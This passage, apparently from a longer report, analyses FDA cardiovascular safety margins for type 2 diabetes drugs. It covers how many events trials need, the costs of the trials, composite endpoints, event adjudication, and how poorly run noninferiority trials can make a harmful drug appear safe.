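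Few real programs would have done so well, because they enrolled healthier patients. One official at the briefing also explained that sponsors often moved the comparison group onto the new drug after about 12 weeks, which ended the comparison. But a sponsor could meet the 1.8 margin by keeping its comparison groups and enrolling sicker patients. The maker of semaglutide did this before approval with a single trial, SUSTAIN-6, which enrolled 3,297 patients and was designed to collect at least 122 events.

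The stricter margin requires a much larger trial. For a harmless drug to have a 90% chance of passing, a trial needs about 122 events at a margin of 1.8, 611 at 1.3, and about 1,260 at 1.2, the strict end of the panel's range. If the FDA had demanded 1.3 before approval, every new diabetes drug would have had to wait for a trial with about 611 events. The 1.8 limit therefore seems to reflect a judgement about how much uncertainty patients could bear for a few years while the sponsor ran the larger trial, and the 1.3 limit a judgement about how much harm could remain possible after it.

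### From ratios to patients

The harm a risk ratio permits depends on how often patients have events without the drug. At the July briefing, Gerald Dal Pan, the FDA's head of drug safety surveillance, said that about 2% to 4% of people with diabetes have a heart attack each year. At 2%, 1,000 patients followed for one year (1,000 patient-years) have 20 events. The table shows how many extra events each limit permits at that rate and at three others.

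| Events per 1,000 patient-years on the comparator | Extra events at a ratio of 1.3 | Extra events at a ratio of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 32 |
| 20 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

These are the largest increases that a drug at each limit could cause, and the likely increase is often much smaller. A drug that passes with an observed ratio of 1.0 may well cause no extra events. But if a million people with the 2% rate take a drug whose upper confidence bound is just below 1.3, the evidence is compatible with almost 6,000 extra events a year.

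In the lowest-risk group, the same ratio of 1.3 permits about one extra event for every 1,700 patients treated for a year. A regulator willing to accept 6 extra events per 1,000 patients a year in that group would have to set the margin at 4.0, which would look reckless. Keeping the margin at 1.3 there requires a very large trial to exclude a very small absolute harm.

The FDA asked sponsors to enrol high-risk patients, so applying the result to everyone else assumes that the drug multiplies risk by about the same factor in all patients. That may not be true. For example, a drug might cause 6 extra events per 1,000 patient-years whatever the patient's starting risk. The risk ratio would then be 1.15 in a trial population with a baseline of 40 events per 1,000 patient-years, which is below both limits, but 2.2 among patients with a baseline of 5.

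### Relative and absolute margins

A regulator could instead write the margin as an absolute number, for example no more than 6 extra events per 1,000 patient-years. This is closer to what a patient would want to know. But investigators choose the number before the trial, using a guess about the event rate, and they often guess too high. When events are rarer than expected, the same absolute margin permits a much larger relative increase.

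Greco, Spagnolo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials*, measured how often adjusting an absolute margin for the observed event rate changes a trial's result. Among 768 studies presented at major cardiology conferences, they found 88 noninferiority trials, 66 of which used an absolute margin. For the 48 comparisons with enough information, they converted the margin to a ratio at the expected event rate, then converted that ratio back to an absolute margin at the observed rate. The result changed in 11 comparisons (23%). Ten comparisons that had claimed noninferiority lost it, and none of the ten papers had warned about the problem in its conclusions.

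ABSORB Japan, a trial of a coronary stent designed to dissolve, was one of the ten. Its investigators expected 9% of patients in the comparison group to have an event, and they allowed an increase of 8.6 percentage points, a ratio of 1.95. Only 3.8% of the comparison group had an event. At that rate, a ratio of 1.95 allows an increase of 3.6 points, which the trial's upper bound of 3.95 points exceeded. The trial enrolled 400 patients, and Greco and colleagues calculated that testing the recalculated margin would have required 2,166.

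The recalculated margin can also be too strict. In POPular Genetics, a trial of using genetic tests to choose anti-clotting drugs, 5.1% of patients in the tested group had events, against 5.9% of the others. The trial still failed the recalculated margin, because its designers had expected a rate of 18.8%, at which their absolute margin of 2 points equaled a ratio of only about 1.10. At the observed rate, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to test that margin. It is hard to believe that doctors needed a trial that large before using a strategy that seemed slightly better.

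Leening and Mahmoud found the same problem in their own set of trials. In the trials with absolute margins, overestimated event rates had enlarged the permitted relative increase by an average factor of 1.65. They recommend using relative margins and continuing each trial until a planned number of events has occurred.

The diabetes rule used relative margins, so a low event rate would make a trial longer or less conclusive without loosening the test. In RECORD, the rosiglitazone trial, events were far rarer than planned, but the relative margin stayed at 1.20. If the investigators had instead set the margin as an absolute increase of 2.2 points a year, a fifth of the rate they expected, the low event rate would have made it equivalent to a ratio of about 1.9, and the inconclusive interim result of 2007 would have passed easily. Greco and colleagues excluded trials that run to a planned number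 of events, so their figure of 23% does not describe the diabetes trials.

A regulator can get most of the advantages of both relative and absolute margins by testing the risk ratio against a margin and publishing the absolute harm that margin would allow in the patients likely to take the drug.

### Whether benefit should widen the margin

Jenkins told reporters that the FDA accepts higher risk, known or unknown, from drugs with significant benefits over existing treatments. But the December guidance set the same two limits for every new type 2 diabetes drug. A drug's benefits counted only in the overall approval decision.

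A wider margin can be reasonable when a drug does something valuable that others cannot. At a baseline rate of 20 events per 1,000 patient-years, moving the margin from 1.3 to 1.5 permits 4 more heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths per 1,000 patients each year, so the extra benefit has to outweigh that harm. A sponsor whose drug lowers blood sugar about as well as several older ones would struggle to justify the wider margin.

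Investigators rarely explain why a benefit justifies the margin they chose. Leening and Mahmoud could identify a benefit to justify some loss in 41 of the 59 trials they reviewed, but only a minority of those 41 explained why it warranted a margin of that size. Two trials tested quicker ways to discharge emergency patients with chest pain. One shortened the stay by 3.3 hours and allowed missed heart attacks to rise by 71%, while the other shortened it by one hour and allowed them to almost triple.

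The promised benefit may also fail to appear. Doctors expected dissolving stents to cause fewer late clots and need a shorter course of anti-clotting drugs, so several trials allowed some loss of efficacy. Longer follow-up showed more late clots than with ordinary stents, patients needed the drugs for longer, and the manufacturer stopped selling the device.

Investigators can also widen the margin without saying so by counting a benefit in the same endpoint as the harm. One trial halved the dose of an anti-clotting drug and counted bleeding together with clots and deaths. The lower dose did better on this combined endpoint, entirely because it halved major bleeding. For clots alone, the upper confidence bound was 1.45, above the 1.31 the trial allowed for the combined endpoint.

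Jenkins suggested a narrower role, in which a drug's benefit affects how certain the FDA must be before approval and how much evidence can wait until afterwards. Under the two-stage rule, this would mean relaxing the 1.8 limit for an unusually valuable drug while keeping 1.3 as the final test. Patients would get the drug sooner, and the sponsor would still have to collect enough events to exclude 1.3.

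## How many events the trial needs

Once a regulator has set the margin and the confidence level, a short calculation gives the number of events a sponsor has to collect. The calculation doesn't use the number of patients or the length of the trial. In most diabetes trials, the events are major adverse cardiovascular events (MACE), meaning cardiovascular deaths, nonfatal heart attacks and nonfatal strokes.

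### The calculation

Statisticians work with the natural logarithm (ln) of the hazard ratio because doubling and halving the risk are equally far from zero on that scale, where zero means no difference. The observed logarithm varies by chance from trial to trial. Its standard error, the usual measure of that variation, is about √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the numbers of events in the two groups. If the groups are the same size and the drug barely changes the event rate, each group has about half of the total number of events, d, and the standard error is about 2/√d.

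The rest takes three steps:

1. The sponsor excludes the margin M if the observed logarithm plus 1.96 standard errors is below ln M. The 1.96, written z_alpha, goes with a two-sided 95% interval.
2. If the drug has no effect on risk, the observed logarithm varies around zero, and nine times out of ten it lands below 1.28 standard errors. The 1.28, written z_beta, sets the trial's power, the probability that it excludes the margin when the drug has a stated true hazard ratio.
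3. The trial therefore has 90% power if 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors fit between zero and ln M.

Setting 3.24 × 2/√d equal to ln M and solving for d gives:

d = 4(z_alpha + z_beta)² / (ln M)² ≈ 42 / (ln M)²

For a margin of 1.3, ln M is 0.262 and its square is 0.0688, so d is 611.

| Margin | Events needed | Sponsor passes if the observed hazard ratio is below | Patient-years at 3 events per 100 patients a year |
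|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88 | 1.32 | 2,900 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 1.26 | 4,100 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 1.17 | 8,500 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 1.11 | 20,400 |
| 1.2 | 1,265 | 1.07 | 42,200 |

Because the logarithm is squared, a small reduction in the margin greatly increases the number of events the trial needs. Lowering the margin from 1.8 to 1.3 multiplies the events by five, and lowering it from 1.3 to 1.2 doubles them again.

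The third column shows how well a drug has to do to pass. With 611 events, a sponsor that observes a ratio of 1.15 fails, even though 1.15 is well below 1.3. With 1,222 events, the sponsor passes at any ratio below about 1.16, but a ratio above about 1.12 would count as harm on the ordinary test.

The FDA chose the 95% level and the margins, but the sponsor chooses the power, because the sponsor bears the loss if a harmless drug fails. At 80% power, a trial needs only 456 events to exclude the 1.3 margin, but one harmless drug in five will fail.

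Sponsors' plans closely match this arithmetic. Hirshberg and Katz (2013), in *Cardiovascular Outcome Studies With Novel Antidiabetes Agents*, estimate that excluding a margin of 1.3 requires about 600 to 700 events. The planners of TECOS, a trial of the diabetes pill sitagliptin, expected 611, according to *Gliptins and Cardiovascular Outcomes*, and SUSTAIN-6 had a target of at least 122.

A trial with unequal groups needs more events. *A randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial to assess safety and tolerability during treatment* describes the plan for a safety trial of Cycloset, another diabetes drug. The plan called for 235 events, based on a margin of 1.5 for serious adverse events of every kind, a looser one-sided error rate of 5%, and 90% power. With these inputs, the formula gives about 208 events for equal groups and 235 when two patients take the drug for every one on placebo.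 The same imbalance would raise the requirement for a margin of 1.3 from 611 events to 687.

### When the drug is not exactly neutral

All these figures assume a true hazard ratio of 1.0, but the sponsor can't know the true ratio in advance. The next table keeps the two standard trial sizes and varies that ratio.

| True hazard ratio | Chance that 122 events exclude 1.8 | Chance that 611 events exclude 1.3 |
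|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | Over 99% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1.1 | 78% | 54% |
| 1.2 | 61% | 17% |
| 1.3 | 44% | 2.5% |

A drug that raises risk by 10% is well inside the final margin, yet it would fail the 611-event trial almost half the time. Restoring 90% power would take about 1,500 events. If the drug instead lowered risk by 10%, about 311 would be enough. The rule therefore requires the fewest events for drugs that protect the heart and far more for drugs that do slight harm. That seems a reasonable incentive, although nobody at the FDA has described it as the purpose.

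The first-stage screen is much weaker than the second. A drug with a true ratio of 1.3 would almost certainly fail the second screen, but it has a 44% chance of meeting the first screen's 1.8 limit and reaching patients in the meantime.

The counts also apply only to the combined endpoint. If 100 of the 611 events are strokes, split evenly between the groups, the upper confidence bound for stroke alone is about 1.48. *Statistical power for MACE and individual secondary endpoints in cardiovascular outcomes trials*, a review of the diabetes trials, found ample power for the combined endpoint but not always for its separate parts.

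### From events to patients

If 3% of patients have an event each year, a trial needs about 20,400 patient-years to observe 611 events. A sponsor could follow 10,200 patients for two years or 5,100 for four. Real trials need somewhat more patients or time, because patients join gradually and some drop out.

Sponsors usually make the trial event-driven, so it runs until the planned number of events has occurred. As Hirshberg and Katz point out, the planned size and length are then only forecasts. If the 10,200 patients have events at 2% a year, the trial takes three years to reach 611 events. If the sponsor stopped after two years, it would have about 400 events, and a harmless drug would have a 75% chance of passing.

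The easiest way to shorten a trial is to enrol sicker patients. Four of the cardiovascular outcome trials (CVOTs), the large trials that sponsors ran under the guidance, show how much difference this makes. The patient numbers and follow-up times below come from *Continued efforts to translate diabetes cardiovascular outcome trials into clinical practice*, and the event counts come from the FDA. The last column is a rough event rate, calculated by dividing the number of events by the product of patients and median follow-up.

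| Trial and drug | Patients | Median follow-up (years) | Events | Events per 100 patients a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAMINE, alogliptin | 5,380 | 1.5 | 621 | 7.7 |
| ELIXA, lixisenatide | 6,068 | 2.1 | 805 | 6.3 |
| LEADER, liraglutide | 9,340 | 3.8 | 1,302 | 3.7 |
| SAVOR-TIMI, saxagliptin | 16,492 | 2.1 | 1,222 | 3.5 |

EXAMINE and ELIXA enrolled only patients with a recent acute coronary syndrome, while LEADER and SAVOR-TIMI also admitted some people who had risk factors but no established cardiovascular disease. EXAMINE recorded its 621 events in about 8,000 patient-years. At SAVOR-TIMI's event rate, 621 events would have taken about 17,500 patient-years.

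The drawback of this saving is that patients in most of these trials had much higher cardiovascular risk than the people who would get the drugs in routine practice, and differed from them in age and sex, according to *Transposition of cardiovascular outcome trial effects to the real-world population of patients*. Doctors have to assume that the hazard ratio also applies to their own patients.

A fast trial can also miss harm that develops slowly. Someone who had a heart attack two months ago may well have another because of damage already done. A drug that slowly worsens the arteries could add little to the high rate of heart attacks in such patients within 18 months, and so pass. EXAMINE's median follow-up was shorter than the two years that the guidance had suggested for controlled trials, and people take diabetes drugs for decades. Schnell, Rydén and colleagues (2016), in *Current perspectives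 on cardiovascular outcome trials in diabetes*, criticise the trials for being too short to measure long-term outcomes and for enrolling patients whose results are hard to apply to everyone else.

### The evidence before and after 2008

Three drugs allow a direct comparison because their sponsors designed the approval programs before the guidance and ran outcome trials after it. The FDA counted the cardiovascular events in both the programs and the trials. The percentages come from applying the power calculation to those counts, assuming equal groups and a harmless drug.

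| Drug | Events in the original application | Chance of excluding 1.8 | Events in the later CVOT | Chance of excluding 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 46% | 1,222 | Over 99% |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 44% | 1,302 | Over 99% |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 24% | 621 | 90% |

Even with a perfectly safe drug, all three applications would have been more likely than not to miss the looser limit. Their chances of meeting it may have been lower still, because approval programs often put more patients on the drug than on the comparator. The two sets of counts also differ in quality, because reviewers in 2008 searched the adverse events that investigators had happened to report, whereas committees in the later trials adjudicated each case.

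Two of the later trials recorded about twice as many events as the 1.3 margin requires. Hirshberg and Katz explain that a sponsor may also want to show that its drug protects the heart, which takes more events. A 90% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit takes about 1,590 events if the drug cuts risk by 15%, and about 510 if it cuts risk by 25%.

### Routes to the two limits

The guidance left sponsors to decide how to collect the events, and three designs were open to them.

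**Pooling the approval trials.** The sponsor uses the meta-analysis of phase 2 and phase 3 trials the guidance recommended. At an event rate of 3% a year, it needs about 4,100 patient-years to have a good chance of excluding 1.8. This is the cheapest route to approval, but the events come from many trials with different patients and comparators, and the sponsor will usually still need a large trial afterwards to exclude 1.3.

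A sponsor can run a small outcome trial first and then a large one. If the first gives a neutral result from 122 events, the sponsor can combine it with a second trial of similar design, which then needs about 489 events to bring the total to 611. If the sponsor analyses the second trial alone, that trial needs all 611. SUSTAIN-6 was a first-stage trial of this type, and 83% of its patients had clinical evidence of cardiovascular disease.

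**The sponsor can use one trial twice.** It starts the full-sized trial before approval, uses the early events to exclude 1.8, and continues the same trial until it can exclude 1.3. With 10,200 patients enrolled and an event rate of 3% a year, the first 122 events take about five months. Those events also count toward the final analysis, and the large trial is already under way when the drug reaches the market. But the FDA approves the drug on very short exposure, and someone has to see the results while the trial is running, which can damage the rest of it. The sponsor of canagliflozin included interim results from its trial, CANVAS, in its application, and later added a second trial, CANVAS-R, to meet its commitment after approval.

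### What it costs, and who pays

Within days of the guidance, Pink Sheet (2008), a trade publication, reported an estimate that a sponsor might have to test 4,000 to 6,000 patients at about $30,000 each, or $120 million to $180 million, plus the cost of long-term follow-up. At $30,000 per patient, a trial of 10,200 patients would cost about $300 million, or roughly $500,000 per event. That is probably a little high, since a large trial with simple procedures can cost less per patient. Hirshberg and Katz say that outcome trials cost "hundreds of millions of dollars". Both worked for AstraZeneca, which had an interest in the subject, and neither source includes audited accounts, so the figures are accurate only to within a factor of two or so.

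The trials were also slow and large. According to dates listed by Schnell and colleagues, SAVOR-TIMI took three years, EXAMINE almost four, LEADER more than five and TECOS more than six. On average, the new trials enrolled over five times as many patients as earlier trials of diabetes drugs. SAVOR-TIMI was expected to supply three to four times as much data as saxagliptin's whole phase 3 program. CAROLINA, a trial of linagliptin, used 700 centres in 45 countries, and sponsors were competing for the same clinics and patients.

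The requirement affects sponsors first, and it was hardest on those whose drugs were already partway through the process. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Diabetes drug delays stir controversy* reported that Takeda had applied for approval of alogliptin before the guidance came out, and that the FDA indicated it might refuse because the cardiovascular data were insufficient. The program had only 18 events, so the FDA's position was unsurprising.

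Requiring these trials makes patients wait longer for new drugs. If alogliptin was safe, every month of delay kept a usable treatment from people who might have preferred it. Some drugs may never be developed, because a company with a fixed research budget that spends $300 million on one outcome trial has that much less for its next compound. Hirshberg and Katz add that the expense may draw money away from studying a drug's other risks. These losses are hard to weigh, because nobody can identify the patients who would have taken a drug that was never developed. Delaying one more drug probably harms patients little when several similar ones are already on sale.

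Later buyers also pay part of the cost, to the extent that companies recover it in their prices. In AJMC's *For payers cost is the downside of continuing cardiovascular outcomes trials*, Snow, a medical director at Aetna, wrote that health plans badly want evidence on outcomes, but that rising drug costs lead to higher premiums.

Before the risk-margin rules, trials cost sponsors less. A sponsor could get a drug approved with a few dozen events, and patients bore any risk those events had not revealed. Outsiders could seldom afford to check for it. Schnell and colleagues note that this is still true, because only industry can afford the trials now required, and independent researchers cannot easily repeat them.

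## Defining and judging the events

The sponsor of a trial that needs 611 events has to decide in advance which outcomes count as events. Someone also has to judge the doubtful cases, such as a patient who goes to hospital with chest pain and leaves without a clear diagnosis, or one who dies at home with nobody present. Both decisions affect the hazard ratio, and careless choices can make it easier for a harmful drug to pass.

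### Why trials combine several outcomes

No single outcome is common enough to use on its own. If heart attacks make up a third of MACE, excluding a risk ratio of 1.3 for heart attacks alone would take a trial about three times as large. *Composite Primary End Points in Cardiovascular Outcomes Trials* (Marx, McGuire and colleagues, 2017) calls combined endpoints a "pragmatic necessity" for this reason.

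The count includes heart attacks because they were the subject of the rosiglitazone dispute, and strokes because they often come from the same disease of the arteries. It has to include cardiovascular death because a drug that killed patients before they reached hospital could otherwise appear to prevent nonfatal heart attacks. The usual analysis counts only each patient's first event, so if a patient has a mild heart attack in March and dies of another in September, only the mild one is counted.

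Combining outcomes works well if the drug affects them all in the same way. Suppose instead that a drug raises heart attacks by 30% and does nothing else. In a trial with equal groups, where each patient has at most one event, the results might look like this:

| Outcome | Events on comparator | Events on drug | Observed ratio | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 200 | 260 | 1.30 | 1.56 |
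| Stroke | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| Cardiovascular death | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 1.22 |
| All MACE | 600 | 660 | 1.10 | 1.23 |

The drug comfortably passes the 1.3 limit on MACE. The increase in heart attacks is statistically significant (the lower confidence bound is 1.08), but combining heart attacks with strokes and deaths makes the increase in MACE only a third as large. In a 611-event trial, a sponsor passes if the observed ratio is below 1.11, so with the same mix of events a drug could pass despite increasing heart attacks by about a third.

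Real drugs can also have different effects on different components of MACE. In EMPA-REG OUTCOME, the trial of empagliflozin, the hazard ratio for MACE was 0.86, but Schnell and colleagues list 0.62 for cardiovascular death and 1.18 for stroke, with an upper bound of 1.56 for the latter. The combined result met the rule, but the stroke result alone would not have. The stroke estimate may well be due to chance, since its interval also includes a reduction in risk. Requiring every component to exclude 1.3 would make the trials several times larger, but a regulator can examine the components separately and ask questions when the estimated effect on one is in the opposite direction from the combined result.

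### Adding softer events

The most common extra outcome that the 2008 guidance allowed is hospital admission for unstable angina, which is chest pain from a sudden shortage of blood to the heart without the lasting muscle damage of a heart attack. Adding it gives four-component MACE, and *Composite Primary End Points* deals mainly with this choice. Some trials have used a five-component version that adds admissions for heart failure, according to *Consensus recommendations for management of patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus*. Sponsors can also count revascularization, a procedure to reopen or bypass a blocked artery.

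Adding components to a composite outcome increases the number of events, which narrows the confidence interval. *Tirzepatide cardiovascular event risk assessment*, a meta-analysis that the sponsor planned for regulators before the diabetes drug was approved, used four components and gives the larger number of events as the reason. The extra events help most before approval, when events are scarcest.

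But the added events are less objective. Whether a patient with chest pain is admitted, or has an artery reopened, depends partly on the doctor, the hospital and local habits, which a drug may not affect. If another 200 patients in each group of the imaginary trial went to hospital for unstable angina, the totals would be 800 and 860. The ratio would fall from 1.10 to 1.08 and the upper bound from 1.23 to 1.18, even though there would be as many extra heart attacks as before.

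If a drug damages the arteries, though, it should also cause more unstable angina, and counting those events adds information. TECOS and ELIXA, the trials of sitagliptin and lixisenatide, both included hospital admission for unstable angina as a fourth component, and neither found an increase in it. Judging by the width of the published intervals, ELIXA had only about 20 such admissions among roughly 800 events, so including them made little difference. TECOS had about 240 among roughly 1,640 events.

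Marx and colleagues conclude that three-component MACE may offer the better balance, partly because doctors can diagnose its components more reliably. They also say no endpoint can be a "gold standard" for all diabetes drugs, because the drugs may affect the heart in different ways. For a margin test, the case for three components seems stronger than they suggest, because the sponsor benefits from counting any common event that its drug does not affect.

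### What an adjudication committee does

The procedure for judging events is similar in most large trials. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) describes it for seven trials sponsored by Novartis, and some of the details come from other trials.

1. **Finding suspected events.** Doctors at each clinic report possible events, and staff may search the trial's database for others. The net is deliberately wide. In the tirzepatide trials the committees reviewed every death, and also procedures to reopen arteries and brief stroke-like attacks, because a heart attack or stroke may lie behind them.
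2. **Collecting records.** The clinic sends a package of documents, such as hospital notes, heart tracings, blood tests and brain scans. The reviewers must not learn from it which treatment the patient received.
3. **Blinded review.** Two experts independently compare the records with the trial's written definitions.
4. **Settling disagreements.** If the two differ, the full committee discusses the case, and the chair breaks any tie.
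5. **Classification.** The committee confirms the event, rejects it or changes its category, for example from angina to heart attack. It classifies each death as cardiovascular, noncardiovascular or undetermined.

Using three reviewers instead of one can remove a lot of error. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, consider reviewers who each mistake a non-event for an event 10% of the time. If they err independently and the majority decides, the error rate falls to 2.8%. If they always agree with one another, it stays at 10%. Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, because they make some of the same mistakes after training in similar ways and reading the same incomplete file.

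### Standard definitions

Committees in different trials produce comparable counts only if they use the same definitions. In 2009, after publishing the diabetes guidance, the FDA brought together academics, professional societies and drug and device manufacturers to write shared definitions. The group issued a draft that July and twice invited public comment. The final version is Hicks, Mahaffey and colleagues (2018), *2017 Cardiovascular and Stroke Endpoint Definitions for Clinical Trials*. TECOS started in December 2008, before the draft existed.

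Deaths needed the most careful rules. The definitions classify a death by its primary cause, the disease or injury that began the chain of events, and not by its mode, the final failure in the body. If kidney failure leads to a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm, the death is noncardiovascular. If a heart attack fills a patient's lungs with fluid, and the patient needs a ventilator and dies of an infection caught from it, the death is cardiovascular. Hicks and colleagues say that such cases are frequent and that reviewers using the same definition may classify them differently.

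Some case files contain too little information to determine the cause of death, and the sponsor must decide beforehand how to count those deaths. The main trials of weekly semaglutide and dulaglutide counted undetermined deaths as cardiovascular, according to *A population‐adjusted indirect comparison of cardiovascular benefits*. This rule keeps the trial from missing a sudden death at home that was really a heart attack. It also includes deaths from other causes, which pull the ratio toward 1.0 if the drug doesn't affect them.

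### Missed events and false events

Committees can make two kinds of error, with very different consequences in a margin test. For example, a drug might have a true ratio of 1.20, with real events in 300 trial patients on the comparator and 360 on the drug.

| What the trial counts | Comparator | Drug | Observed ratio | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the real events and no others | 300 | 360 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
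| Four in five of the real events | 240 | 288 | 1.20 | 1.42 |
| All the real events plus 150 false ones per group | 450 | 510 | 1.13 | 1.29 |

Missing a fifth of the events in both groups doesn't change the ratio, but it widens the interval, which makes it harder for the sponsor to pass. False events push the ratio toward 1.0 and narrow the interval, and in this example they turn a failure into a pass. A low error rate is enough to cause this. With 5,000 patients in each group, about 4,700 on the comparator have no real event, and wrongly counting an event for 3% of them produces roughly 150 false events.

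In a trial meant to show a benefit, the same false events would hurt the sponsor by making the benefit look smaller. A sponsor testing for harm has no such reason to remove them, which is a good argument for having an independent committee do it. The FDA credited the post-2008 reviews with "more specificity", meaning they counted fewer false events.

Kahan and colleagues advise against the common practice of sending the committee only the cases that a clinic already suspects, because the committee then can't find events that the clinic missed. Their calculations use the difference in percentage points between groups, which shrinks with both missed events and false positives. If both error rates are 15%, a true difference of 20 points looks like 14. The diabetes rule uses a ratio instead. If clinics miss events at the same rate in both groups, the ratio stays the same and only its precision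 falls, so the practice does less damage under that rule than they suggest.

### Does adjudication change the result?

Committee review usually changes the number of events much more than the hazard ratio. ADVANCE, a trial in diabetic patients, is a typical case. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results* reports that clinics recorded a main outcome in 2,443 participants over a median of five years. The committee confirmed 2,077 of these (85%), and a database search added 48. Blood pressure treatment reduced these outcomes by 8% by the clinics' count (confidence interval from a 1% increase to a 15% reduction) and by 9% by the committee's count (0% to 17%).

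In POINT, a trial of anti-clotting drugs in 4,881 patients, independent review also did not substantially change the estimated effect, according to *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results*. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results* reports the same for serious adverse events in ENOS, a stroke trial.

In the seven Novartis trials, with 46,691 patients, committees confirmed between 88% and 99% of the cardiovascular deaths that clinics reported, but only 62% to 88% of the hospital admissions for heart failure. Hazard ratios based on the clinics' counts and the committees' counts agreed well for deaths (an R² of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well for heart failure admissions (0.57).

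Many of the rejected heart failure admissions were probably real. In PARADIGM-HF, the largest of those heart failure trials, 36.7% of patients with a confirmed admission later died, as did 36.4% of those with a rejected one, compared with 14.2% of patients with no admission. Wandel and colleagues note that strict criteria can make a committee reject an event only because its paperwork is incomplete. Several of the investigators worked for Novartis, which would save money if regulators dropped the requirement, but that conflict of interest would not easily explain the death rates.

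The broadest evidence comes from Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a systematic review of 47 trials with 275,078 patients. For each trial, it divided the odds ratio from the clinics' count by the one from the committee's count. The average ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.04, so on average the committees made no difference to the estimated effect.

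A 3% or 4% shift could still matter to a drug whose upper bound is 1.28, and an average shift is a poor guide to how much a small body of evidence would change. A few misjudged heart attacks can alter the result of a small meta-analysis, like the one on rosiglitazone, much more than that of a large trial.

Committees can also introduce bias. Serebruany, Ziai and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Central Event Adjudication on the PLATO Trial Results*, examined a trial of the anti-clotting drugs ticagrelor and clopidogrel, using records they obtained by suing the FDA. The committee and the clinics disagreed on 211 of the 1,878 main-endpoint events, and 139 of those disagreements favoured ticagrelor while 72 favoured clopidogrel. Serebruany and colleagues argue that ticagrelor's benefit depended on the committee's decisions, and that the committee's members may not have been properly blinded.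 But the paper has serious faults. Several of its confidence intervals don't contain the corresponding ratio, including one for heart attacks that runs from 2.79 to 43.94 for a ratio of 2.31. Across all 10,704 adjudicated events, the disagreements were almost balanced, at 2,706 to 2,535. The accusation is unproven, but the possibility of such bias is a reason not to let sponsors help choose the reviewers.

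### Doing without a committee

If adjudication committees rarely change a trial's result, sponsors could save time by relying on the clinics' own judgments. Wandel and colleagues cite an estimate that each event corrected by adjudication costs more than £2,000. An FDA advisory panel split over the value of committees in 2018 but wanted faster data collection and suggested electronic health records and mobile devices, according to the agency's *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019).

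Cost is a weak argument against using a committee to review events in a company's diabetes trial. If the committee confirms 85% of reports, the trial needs about 720 reports to reach 611 confirmed events, and the committee corrects about 110 reports. At £2,000 per correction, that is about £220,000, and even ten times as much would be around 1% of the cost of a $300 million trial. Cost is a stronger argument for a publicly funded trial with a small budget.

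Health records would help most with finding events, because a search of hospital records doesn't depend on clinic staff remembering to send a form. Someone still has to interpret the records to decide whether a doubtful admission was a heart attack. A sensible compromise would be to search the records automatically for every possible event and have the committee judge only the ambiguous ones, which would find missed events without counting more false ones.

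### When doctors know the treatment

The Cochrane average combines blinded and open-label trials, which gave different results. In the 35 trials where the clinics' assessors did not know which treatment each patient received, the ratio was again 1.00. In two trials with unblinded assessors, where the committee found its events independently of the clinics, the ratio was 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12), which suggests that the clinics exaggerated the benefit of the new treatment. In ten more, the committee judged only events that unblinded assessors had picked out, and the ratio was 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27). Both intervals include 1.00, but the three groups differed by more than chance would usually produce (P = 0.03).

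Open-label cancer trials provide similar evidence. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* found that local doctors slightly overestimated how well drugs delayed tumour growth, compared with central reviewers. This finding is based on a small number of trials, because only about half of those that used both kinds of assessor published both results.

The FDA advises that adjudication is especially valuable in open-label trials, but, as in RECORD, a committee can judge only the cases it receives. A doctor who trusts the new drug may attribute a patient's chest pain to indigestion and never report it. In the example above, a drug with a true ratio of 1.20 failed the 1.3 limit with 360 events against 300. If clinics did not report 10% of the events on the drug but reported all of those on the comparator, the count would be 324 against 300, the ratio 1.08 and the upper bound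 1.26, so the drug would pass. If they missed 20% of the events in both groups, the ratio would stay at 1.20 and the drug would still fail.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction, if doctors who distrust a drug look harder for its harms. Investigators can reduce the bias by collecting every hospital admission, whether or not the doctor suspects a heart attack, and by checking deaths from any cause, which need no diagnosis. Hiding from doctors and patients which treatment each patient receives is more reliable than either method.

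## Why careless trials make a drug look safe

Unreported heart attacks are one of several faults that can help a harmful drug pass a margin test. Schumi and Wittes warn that noninferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". In their extreme example, a randomization mistake puts half of each group on the new drug and half on the comparator. The two groups will then have about the same results however dangerous the new drug is, and the trial will very probably find it noninferior.

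This kind of sloppiness hurts a sponsor that wants to show a benefit. If a drug truly reduces the event rate by 20%, a trial with 844 events has a 90% chance of showing the benefit. If patients assigned to the drug spend 40% of their follow-up not taking it, the reduction shrinks to 12% and the chance falls to 46%. Such a sponsor will therefore pay clinic staff to keep patients on treatment.

Statisticians use the term "dilution" for this shift toward a ratio of 1.0. In a margin test, it has no effect on a harmless drug, whose ratio is already 1.0, but it makes a harmful drug more likely to pass.

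### How each fault changes the ratio

A drug with a true hazard ratio of 1.3, exactly the diabetes rule's final margin, would wrongly pass a perfectly run trial with 611 events 2.5% of the time. Anything that moves the expected result from 1.3 toward about 1.11, the highest observed hazard ratio that passes, raises that chance.

The most common fault is that patients stop taking the drug. Suppose patients assigned to the drug are off it for 40% of their follow-up, and their risk drops from 1.3 times the comparator's to the comparator's level the day they stop. Their average event rate is then 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.18 times the comparator's, and the drug passes about 22% of the time. If the damage outlasts the treatment, as it might with a drug that narrows the arteries, the ratio falls less.

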